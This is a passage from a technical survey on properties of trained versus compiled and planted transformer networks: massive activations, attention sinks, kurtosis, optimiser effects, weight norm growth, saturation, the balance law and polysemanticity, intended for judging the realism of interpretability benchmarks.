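The attention layer that follows first normalises each token's vector. LLaMA's version, RMSNorm, rescales the vector to a length of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. Applying this to the four values from the example gives a striking result. (The calculation leaves out the learned scale that follows, and it assumes that the two smaller values belong to the full stop or line break.)

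| Token | Two largest magnitudes | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 |
| Full stop or line break | 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 |

The two tokens differ by a factor of three before normalisation, but afterwards the attention layer receives practically the same vector from both, in every text. Normalisation shrinks a typical value of 0.2 at the first token to about 0.004, which leaves almost no information about the original token.

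An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to. Tokens with massive activations always have nearly the same key, and in some heads the queries match this key better than they match most other keys. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the scores for these tokens are slightly positive while many other scores are negative, so the softmax gives most of the attention to these tokens, which are called attention sinks.

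Attention that a head does not need elsewhere goes to the sink, much as it goes to the default token in Tracr. The head then adds a nearly constant vector to every token. Near the end of the network, another MLP layer cancels the massive activations by adding values of opposite sign.

Mao and colleagues tested the link between spike and sink in LLaMA-3.2-1B by overwriting the gating channel at the first token. Normally, the first token receives 0.89 of the attention in the next layer, averaged over heads and tokens. Setting the channel to −7.5 or lower reduced this to about 0.46 and eliminated the massive activations. The 0.46 is hard to interpret without knowing the sentence lengths, because evenly spread attention would give the first token 0.29 in a ten-token sentence.

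In the same experiment, the sink stayed at about 0.89 for every value of the channel from −2.5 upwards, including the values that ordinary tokens have. Other parts of the first token's vector must therefore help to make it a sink.

### Architectures that remove the spikes

If models use massive activations as biases, giving them explicit biases should make the activations unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each attention head in GPT-2 one learned key and one learned value that don't belong to any token. They trained this version, a standard GPT-2, and a GPT-2 with an extra token at the start of every text. All three performed equally well, but only the version with explicit biases had no massive activations.

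In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) also tried this remedy on a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters. They conclude that it is model-specific and sometimes ineffective.

A related proposal changes the softmax itself by adding 1 to the denominator, so that the share for a score $z_i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{z_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The shares can then sum to less than one, so a head with nothing to fetch can attend to nothing. This is the same as an explicit bias whose key and value are both zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues mention it among several proposed alternatives to softmax, but their experiments concern normalisation and gating. They trained many versions of a LLaMA-style model with 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention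 sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalise only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
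| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Several small changes to the normalisation reduce the largest activation by a factor of seven or more while perplexity stays the same or improves. A good language model therefore doesn't need massive activations. Some of these models might still meet the definition, however, since values of 153 and 520 exceed 100 and the table gives no medians.

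The gating results support the idea that sinks let heads switch off. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. If that number depends on the current token, the model can switch the head off directly, and the sinks almost disappear along with the spikes. A fixed gate can't respond to the input, so most of the sinks remain.

Attention sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function gives many sinks but no very large values, while training only on late positions gives few sinks and values ten times the usual size. A benchmark network with attention sinks may therefore not have massive activations, and massive activations need not be mainly for attention.

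### Recent open models

Massive activations remain common in newer models. Owen and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText for a range of open models before and after setting the massive activations to zero. Seven of them show how much the results vary:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
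| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | none found |

Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025, has activations above 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold. But Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 hardly depend on their massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models depend on them, so researchers have to test each model. Setting massive activations to their mean did almost no harm in any model in the table that has them.

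Other 2025 models with massive activations include QwQ-32B, Ministral-3-3B and at least three sizes of Qwen3. Mao and colleagues used a December 2025 version of Ministral-3-3B.

OLMo-2-7B is the most useful case for a realism check because it is a naturally trained language model with no massive activations. A researcher who took their absence as evidence of a hand-built network would misclassify it. Its 7-billion-parameter predecessor had massive activations and collapsed without them. The change may come from normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the normalisation arrangement that has the lowest value in their table, 92, to Olmo 3, a later model in the same family.

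### Kurtosis and its limits

Kurtosis condenses the size of outliers into one number. For a vector with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$, the uncentred version is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2\right)^2}.$$

The kurtosis of a $d$-dimensional vector is 1 if all entries have the same magnitude, about 3 if they follow a Gaussian distribution, and $d$ if only one entry is nonzero. A vector with 4,095 entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and one entry of 1,000 has a kurtosis of about 4,060. The first token's activation vector in LLaMA2-7B, which has two massive values, has a kurtosis of roughly 2,500.

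Kurtosis is unreliable for recognising compiled networks because it does not depend on a vector's overall magnitude. In the compiled frac_prevs network, the vector for a letter has three ones and eleven zeros after the embedding layer. Its kurtosis is 14/3, or about 4.67, which is higher than a Gaussian vector's, although no value exceeds 1. Kurtosis also depends on the width of the network. Three ones in a stream of 4,096 coordinates would give a kurtosis of 1,365, and a single one would give the maximum of 4,096, which is higher than the first token's kurtosis in LLaMA2-7B.

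He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, calculate each coordinate's root mean square over all tokens, then take the kurtosis of these values across coordinates. This is convenient for tracking outlier dimensions during training, but it can't distinguish them from massive activations. For example, a coordinate that is 2,560 at one token in 4,096 and zero elsewhere has a root mean square of 2,560/64 = 40, the same as a coordinate that is 40 at every token.

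He and colleagues also use the ratio of the largest magnitude to the median magnitude at each token. In frac_prevs this ratio is undefined because the median is zero. A useful report on a benchmark network would therefore give the largest magnitude, the median, the fraction of exact zeros, and the tokens and coordinates where the largest values occur.

### The role of Adam

The outliers of trained models lie along individual coordinates, although nothing in an architecture with RMSNorm favours coordinate 1415, for example, over a direction that mixes many coordinates. After merging the learned scale into the weights, researchers could rotate the residual stream of such a network without changing the output, because a rotation preserves the length of a vector.

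In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed outlier dimensions to the Adam optimiser and confidently ruled out layer normalisation and limited floating-point precision as causes.

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 4, plain gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes 5 and 0, plain gradient descent still takes the same step. Adam now moves only along the first new coordinate, which is a different direction from before. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and this can give individual coordinates a special role.

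*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a LessWrong post, reports that a language model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple stories, developed outlier dimensions when trained with Adam but had no special coordinates when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. The model trains in less than 15 minutes on one modern processor, so researchers can easily use it as a control.

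He et al. compared AdamW with SOAP, an optimiser that rotates the weights into better-suited coordinates, applies AdamW, and then rotates them back. The table shows kurtosis averaged over the layers of 125-million-parameter models, with perplexity in brackets.

| Architecture | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 (15.40) | 5.1 (14.80) |
| Gated attention | 28.8 (14.99) | 16.7 (14.65) |
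| No standard normalisation | 12.0 (14.96) | 1.2 (14.71) |

SOAP reduces kurtosis in every architecture and improves prediction. In the standard architecture, it lowers perplexity after 8-bit rounding from 59.0 to 16.4. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) gives a proof that the main source of kurtosis growth is no larger with SOAP than with optimisers that treat each weight separately, though its application is image compression, not language.

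The gated models still have fairly high kurtosis, which seems to conflict with the results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The gates came from an earlier design. He and colleagues measured a kurtosis of only 4.5 with that design when they used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and a smaller learning rate. Removing dropout raised the kurtosis to 28.8. A gate alone may therefore not prevent outliers under every training recipe.

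These experiments also do not settle how much of the effect concerns massive activations, because this form of kurtosis does not separate them from outlier dimensions. They show that the optimiser alone can cause large differences in outliers between two language models with the same architecture and data. Researchers therefore need to match the optimiser when comparing activations as well as spectra.

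### Compiled and planted networks

LLaMA2-7B has learned rough equivalents of Tracr's default token and constant coordinate, but its constants are more than a thousand times larger. Tracr doesn't need large values because it has no normalisation to counteract and stores the constant in its own coordinate.

On the input "bos x a c x", the frac_prevs network has a kurtosis of about 2.6 after the embedding layer, by the measure that He and colleagues use. This is within the range for trained models in the table above, so kurtosis alone would not identify the network as compiled. Its activations differ from those of a typical language model far more in absolute size than in kurtosis.

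However, large activations are easy to imitate. Someone could set Tracr's constant coordinate to 1,000 instead of 1 and divide every weight that multiplies it by 1,000. The network would compute the same function and have an activation of 1,000 at every token. Restricting the large value to the first token would take slightly more work. The presence or absence of a massive activation therefore doesn't prove whether a network was trained or compiled.

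The evidence on massive activations in SIIT networks is indirect, because neither of the realism checks by Gupta and colleagues measured activation size. The InterpBench transformers used by Tan and colleagues have no normalisation layers, so a huge value at one token would not become a bounded constant vector before reaching the attention layer, and could not produce an attention sink the way it does in LLaMA2-7B. Massive activations are therefore unlikely in these models, and equally unlikely in natural networks with the same architecture.

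Small attention heads may have a similar effect. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced the head dimension of their 7-billion-parameter model from 128 to 16, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 9.8% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 315. InterpBench's indirect-object model is 64 wide with four heads, which would normally also give each head 16 dimensions. If this model has no sinks, the reason could be its size rather than its planted circuit.

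SIIT networks seem to reproduce the function of massive activations on a smaller scale. In Case 4, the brackets task, some components outside the circuit matter under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, like LLaMA2-7B's massive activations. A method that relies on zero ablation will therefore rate these constant activations as important in both networks.

Researchers could easily run each released InterpBench model on its own task, record the largest and median activation magnitudes at every layer, and do the same for natural networks trained with the same optimiser. Training a second set of natural networks with normalisation layers would then show whether any difference from language models comes from the lack of normalisation or from the small size of the task.

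## Norm growth during training

Norm growth happens over time, so researchers need checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to observe it. They need only the finished network to measure a weight spectrum or a massive activation. A compiled network has no checkpoints, but larger weights also affect a finished network's behavior, especially its attention.

### T5's weights over time

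In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) measured the weight norm of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, at 104 checkpoints. The norm grew almost exactly in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps ($r^2 = 1.00$). The norms of later layers grew faster than those of earlier ones, but also as $\sqrt{t}$. These figures cover only the encoder, the half of T5 that reads the input. Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller language models, with 38 million parameters, and the norm grew in all of them.

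### From larger weights to all-or-nothing attention

An attention score is the product of a query and a key. If the layer normalises its input, doubling both the query weights and the key weights multiplies every score by four. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 1:

| Factor on query and key weights | Difference in scores | Share of the higher-scoring token |
|---|---|---|
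| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9999 |

Merrill and colleagues define the saturated version of a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ as the limit of $f(x; c\theta)$ as $c$ goes to infinity, and call a network saturated if it behaves like this limit. In the limit, each attention head attends equally to the tokens with the highest score and to no others. They prove that a network approaches its saturated version if all its weights keep growing at the same rate.

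Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 leaves the activations of some trained models pointing in a similar direction. In the final layer, the cosine similarity between the activations before and after was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but only 0.65 for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa reached 0.94 one layer earlier. The small models reached 1.00. Networks with random weights scored about 0, except for T5, so T5's architecture or starting weights may contribute to its high score, along with training.

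Most heads in the small models either attended to about one token or spread their attention over about 41, the average number available. Tracr builds its heads from the same two operations, picking out a token and averaging over several.

Saturation also depends on input length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that a transformer can approximate all-or-nothing attention at a fixed length, but the approximation breaks down on longer inputs. If one token's attention score is 9 higher than every other token's, it gets 99% of the attention among 100 tokens but only 45% among 10,000.

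Newer evidence weakens the link between norm growth and saturation. *$S^3$* (2026) tracks attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, across checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. On ten fixed texts, all of the decrease in entropy occurred in about the first 2% of training. If the model's weights kept growing after that, the growth did not make its attention more concentrated on average.

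Many recent models normalise their queries and keys before multiplying them, so larger query and key weights cannot raise the attention scores directly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model that does this without a learned scale. Its heads have 128 dimensions, so with the usual division by $\sqrt{128}$ no score can exceed about 11.3, however large the weights become.

### Why the norm grows

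The simplest explanation comes from classification. Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and one input $x$. Examples of class A have $x = 1$ and examples of class B have $x = -1$. The network answers A if $wx$ is positive, so any positive $w$ classifies everything correctly. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows:

| $w$ | Loss | Training time needed, starting from $w = 0$ |
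|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,035 |

The last column assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The values come from $dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w)$, which gives $t = e^w + w - 1$. The weight grows forever, but only logarithmically. With a squared-error loss and targets of 1 and −1, training would instead stop at $w = 1$.

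When there are several inputs, the direction of the weights matters too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent slowly turns its weights towards the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Scaling up the weights makes the classifier more confident but doesn't change the margin.

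This explanation probably doesn't account for T5. Its weights grew much faster than logarithmically, and no model can predict missing text with certainty, so unlimited confidence would raise the loss. Merrill and colleagues instead suggest that the training steps are nearly at right angles to the weights. If $\delta$ is a step, then

$$\|\theta + \delta\|^2 = \|\theta\|^2 + 2\,\theta \cdot \delta + \|\delta\|^2.$$

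When each step is at a right angle to the weights, a step of length $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared norm, so after $t$ steps the norm is about $s\sqrt{t}$. In T5, the cosine between the step and the weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero. The step length was erratic at first and later grew slowly, whereas the theory predicts a roughly constant length. Merrill and colleagues consider this growth small enough for the theory to remain reasonable. If the steps pointed along the weights, the same theory would allow the norm to grow as fast as $e^{\sqrt{t}}$.

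A cosine near zero between the weights and the step may still matter. Once the weight vector is 100 times as long as the step, a cosine of 0.005 adds as much to the squared norm as the step's own squared length does.

This explanation is also in some tension with the proof about saturation, which requires the weights to converge in direction. As evidence that they do, Merrill and colleagues cite the growing similarity between successive T5 checkpoints. But successive checkpoints also grow more similar in a random walk, because a step of fixed length turns a longer vector less. In a random walk, the expected cosine between the weights at steps $t$ and $2t$ is still only about 0.71, however large $t$ is. Comparing T5 checkpoints at steps $t$ and $2t$ would show whether their direction converged.

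### Weight decay and equilibrium

Most developers now use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate $\eta$, decay coefficient $\lambda$ and optimiser update $u$, the new weights are

$$W_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,u.$$

If a layer's output is normalised, multiplying its weights by any positive number leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector, so every plain gradient step increases the vector's norm. Weight decay reduces the norm by an amount proportional to its size, so the two effects eventually cancel.

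Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated where this happens by treating training as a random walk. With AdamW, the gradients add about $\eta^2 C$ to the squared norm per step, where $C$ is the number of weights, and weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2$. Setting these equal gives

$$\|W\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta\, C}{2\lambda}}.$$

Neither the data nor the starting weights appear in this formula.

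The training settings of OPEN-1B allow a rough check of the formula. At the highest learning rate, $\eta = 0.00045$, and a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.1$, it gives a typical weight of 0.047, compared with about 0.02 at the start. The squared norm should cover 63% of the distance to equilibrium in $1/(2\eta\lambda)$, or about 11,000 steps (52 billion tokens). This reasonably matches the query and key norms, which stopped growing after about 120 to 180 billion of the 400 billion training tokens. The value norms kept growing until the end of training, although their growth slowed over time, and they grew faster in later layers.

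In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tracked the query, key and value weight norms of a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. The norms rose quickly while the learning rate was increasing and fell as it decreased, as the formula predicts. The result for the value weights differs from that for OPEN-1B, so the theory seems to describe those weights less reliably. When Wen and colleagues doubled the learning rate and halved the weight decay, the query and key norms roughly doubled, but the training loss hardly changed.

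Hyperball removes norm growth altogether by resetting each attention and MLP matrix to its starting norm after every step. For models of this size, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training tokens to reach the same losses as Muon with Hyperball. A good language model can therefore have attention and MLP matrices with the same norms they started with.

Merrill and colleagues did see the norm grow with mild weight decay. When they trained their small models for five passes through the data with a coefficient of 0.01, the norm kept growing after the first pass. But from shorter, one-pass runs with varied coefficients and learning rates, they put the threshold for growth between 0.001 and 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with growth at 0.01. Either way, OPEN-1B's coefficient of 0.1 is ten times larger than the one in their five-pass runs. The $\sqrt{t}$ growth of T5 is thus one possible result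 of ordinary training, and the final norm may reflect the optimiser settings more than what the network learned.

### The balance law

Gradient descent also constrains how a neuron's weights divide between its input and its output. Take a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. With input weights $w$ and output weight $a$, it contributes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ to the network's output. Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to this contribution. Under gradient flow,

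$$\frac{da}{dt} = -g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -g\,a\,x \ \text{ if } w \cdot x > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2a$, and taking the dot product of the second with $2w$, gives the same result both times:

$$\frac{d}{dt}a^2 = -2\,a\,g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x) = \frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2.$$

The difference $a^2 - \|w\|^2$ therefore never changes. This holds for each training example and so for their average. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the same result for every neuron in deep ReLU networks, with the squared norm of the neuron's output weights in place of $a^2$. Summing over the neurons in a layer shows that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers is also constant.

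Suppose a neuron has one input, with input weight $w$ and output weight $a$ that both start between −0.1 and 0.1. Gradient flow then keeps $a^2 - w^2$ within 0.01 of zero. If the neuron learns to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, both weights must end within about 0.3% of 1. A hand-written neuron with $w = 100$ and $a = 0.01$ computes the same function, but its difference is about −10,000, so gradient flow could not have produced it from small starting weights.

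Real training departs from gradient flow in several ways. With steps of finite size $\eta$, each step changes the difference by

$$\eta^2\left(g_a^2 - \|g_w\|^2\right),$$

where $g_a$ and $g_w$ are the gradients for the output and input weights. The change is tiny for small steps but can accumulate when steps are large. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, derived an error bound for stochastic gradient descent that also scales with the square of the step size.

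Adam violates the conservation law even with very small steps, because it moves every weight by a similar amount. Suppose a neuron has 64 input weights and one output weight, all starting near zero, and Adam moves each of them by 0.1. The output weight is then 0.1 and the norm of the input weights is 0.8, so the difference between their squares is −0.63 instead of staying near zero. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found numerically that two-layer linear networks and attention layers have no conserved quantities, except when each layer has a single weight. In that case $|a| - |w|$ is constant, so training from near zero still could not produce the neuron with weights of 100 and 0.01.

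Under gradient flow with equal weight decay on a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, the difference between their squared norms shrinks towards zero as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. A large imbalance is therefore a reason to suspect that someone wrote or rescaled the weights. Most transformers are trained with Adam in finite steps, which can leave a moderate imbalance without any such editing.

### Growth across the layers

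The norm of the residual stream can also grow from one layer to the next within a single forward pass, which is separate from the growth of the weights over training. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of an ordinary token's vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, a nearly fivefold increase. The first token's norm instead rises steeply and later falls. In some other models, including several from EleutherAI, norms decrease in the later layers.

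If each layer wrote a vector of the same length in a random direction, the stream's squared norm would grow linearly with depth, so adding vectors does not by itself explain exponential growth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth of this kind for transformers that normalise the input of each layer. For the stream's norm to grow by 4.5% per layer from outputs at right angles to it, each layer must write a vector about 30% as long as the stream. Normalisation removes the stream's length from each layer's input, so later layers need larger weights or learned scales to write these longer vectors.

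GPT-2 XL fits this account. The norms of its $W_{OV}$ matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the outputs of its attention layers. Between layers 30 and 43, its MLP outputs for random inputs of constant size also grow exponentially with depth. A plausible but unproven explanation is that a layer with no information about the residual stream's norm cannot easily cancel old information exactly, but can easily outweigh it with a larger output.

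The architecture strongly affects this growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports norms up to 120 times as large in standard models as in versions designed to be insensitive to the norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares the variance of the stream, which is roughly proportional to its squared norm, in models with 1.3 billion parameters. At the last layer, a standard model had about 3.5 times the variance of one with Layer-Norm Scaling, a method for suppressing growth. A model using the LayerRoPE method had four times the variance of the standard model. Developers propose both methods that reduce growth and methods that increase it as improvements, so neither strong nor weak growth across layers is a reliable sign of good training.

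### Saturation, balance and margins in benchmark networks

A compiled network is saturated from the start because Tracr multiplies its attention scores by 100, but the similarity measure that Merrill and colleagues used can miss this. In the frac_prevs network, multiplying every weight by 1,000 multiplies the token coordinates by $1{,}000$, is_x by $1{,}000^3$ and frac_prevs by $1{,}000^5$, because the later variables depend on more matrices and there is no normalisation to remove the extra scale. At the last token of "bos x a c x", the cosine similarity between the activations before and after scaling is only about 0.24, although the attention pattern is practically unchanged. Comparing attention patterns directly is therefore a better test of saturation in networks without normalisation.

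Compiled neurons can also satisfy the balance law, as Tracr's neuron for is_x does when its input and output weights are both 1. Attention has a similar law for query and key weights under gradient flow. If a compiler writes a score weight of 100 as 100 times 1, the squares of the two factors differ by 9,999, but if it writes 10 times 10, the difference is zero. Balance therefore depends on how the compiler divides the weights. Rescaling them leaves the function unchanged, so it can also serve as a control test for discovery methods.

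The norm of the residual stream in frac_prevs hardly grows. At the last token, it is 1.73 after the embedding layer, 2 after the network writes is_x, and 2.06 at the end. The network has only four layers, so this is weak evidence of how a deep compiled network would behave. But Tracr's layers read the stream without normalising it, so the values they write don't have to keep growing.

SIIT networks for most InterpBench tasks are trained with cross-entropy, which rewards larger weights even after every answer is correct. SIIT also requires correct answers when activations come from other inputs, which may push the network towards larger margins than ordinary training would. Larger margins would fit the small gradients that Gupta and colleagues found. But they stopped training once a network passed every test, so a natural network that trained for longer could be even more confident. The two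 tasks with numerical answers use squared error, which does not reward weight growth in this way.

Researchers could test this by training natural and SIIT networks with the same settings, including weight decay and number of steps, and saving checkpoints. They could then compare the weight norms, the sharpness of attention and the gap between the two highest answer scores. If the gap differs while the weight norms are similar, SIIT has probably changed more than the overall scale of the network.

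## Polysemantic neurons and attempts to build them into benchmarks

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers can measure weight norms and spectra without knowing what a network's inputs mean, but measuring polysemanticity requires deciding which kinds of input count as unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity to work on image models in 2016 and 2017, which found, for instance, a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies.

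### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, but a network can have the first without the second. Suppose two neurons represent two features $f_1$ and $f_2$, and ignore the activation function:

$$n_1 = f_1 + f_2, \qquad n_2 = f_1 - f_2.$$

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. There are as many neurons as features, and the two directions are at right angles, so the next layer can recover $f_1$ exactly as half the sum of the neurons and $f_2$ as half the difference. With three features and two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature, and exact recovery is no longer possible in general. Superposition among neurons therefore implies polysemantic neurons, but not the reverse. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an online post, cites a glossary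 by the researcher Neel Nanda that draws the same distinction.

The difference matters for testing sparse autoencoders, which are used to find more directions than the network has dimensions. In the two-neuron example, a rotation is enough to separate the features. A benchmark with many polysemantic neurons may therefore still lack the problem sparse autoencoders are meant to solve.

### Why sparse features share dimensions

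The usual explanation of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a very small network to compress a list of $n$ features $x$ into $m$ numbers $h$ and then reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and a column of zeros means the network ignores that feature. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on more important features.

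Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than $m$ features, because any overlap between directions adds more error than the extra feature removes. With the ReLU, it can store more, because some overlap no longer causes error. If only one feature is active and its direction points away from another feature's direction, the second feature gets a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero.

The tradeoff appears even with two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other ($W = [1, 0]$), or store both in opposite directions ($W = [1, -1]$). Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. If the network ignores the second feature, the best constant output for that feature is its mean, $p/2$, and the expected squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it stores both with no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, and the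 expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

| Probability that a feature is active | Error with one feature stored | Error with both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

For rare features, ignoring one adds a loss roughly proportional to $p$, the probability that it occurs, but sharing adds a loss proportional to $p^2$, because two features interfere only when they occur together. Sharing gives the lower loss once $p$ falls below about 0.57. Elhage and colleagues found an abrupt switch of this kind both in a theoretical calculation and in trained networks.

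### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, two dimensions and $p = 0.05$, the directions form a regular pentagon. If each has length 1, the overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Feature 1 alone, with a value of 1, therefore gives these readings:

| Feature | Angle to feature 1 | Reading | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
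| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the largest overlaps and leaves a false reading of 0.31 for each of the two neighbours. A bias of −0.45 would remove these completely, with the directions lengthened to 1.2 to compensate. But any feature with a value below 0.31 would then disappear, and a value of 0.5 would come out as 0.28. The trained network has a slight negative bias, which is a compromise between false readings and weakened or lost features.

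Errors are much worse when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their readings fall to 0.19 while the absent feature 2 gets 0.62, so the network would output the wrong feature. However, two or more of the five features are active only about 2.3% of the time at $p = 0.05$. At $p = 0.5$ this would rise to 81%, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much room a feature gets by its dimensionality,

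$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself. In the pentagon, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension and the five together use two. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at such fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/3 for triangles. The researchers suspect that this geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model. Even in the pentagon, if one feature becomes rare enough, the network drops it and stores the other four as two opposite pairs.

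The pentagon also shows why superposition forces polysemanticity. If feature 1 lies along the first coordinate, that coordinate responds to all five features and the second responds to all but feature 1. Rotating the pentagon can change these counts, but no rotation makes each coordinate respond to only one feature.

### Polysemanticity by chance

Lecomte et al. (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes link two unrelated features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to regularisation and noise in the neurons.

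As a rough illustration, suppose a network has 64 features and 640 neurons, and each feature starts with its largest weight on a random neuron. There are 2,016 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 640 chance of sharing a neuron, so about three pairs will share one on average, even though the network has ten times as many neurons as features. If training concentrates each feature on the neuron where its weight started largest, the shared neurons end up polysemantic.

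*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. It is unclear how much the mechanism contributes to polysemanticity in language models. For benchmarks, the mechanism means that a polysemantic neuron is not evidence of superposition, and that widening a network may not remove all of its polysemantic neurons.

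### No agreed measure

Polysemanticity has no standard measure comparable to a weight norm. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selects the 30% of neurons that respond most strongly to each class of text and calculates how much the selections overlap. In GPT-2, the overlap between positive and negative film reviews was over 60%, well above the 30% or so expected from two random selections. But both classes consist of English film reviews, so a neuron that responds only to words about films would be in both selections without being polysemantic.

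A neuron can also seem to represent several concepts when it only detects a word with several meanings. For example, it may fire on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word, and proposes a measure of how much shared words matter.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it takes up. This is close to the toy model's dimensionality measure and avoids judgements about meaning, but it requires a complete list of the features, which researchers don't have for a language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that labelling neurons doesn't reveal how many features there are or how their directions are arranged.

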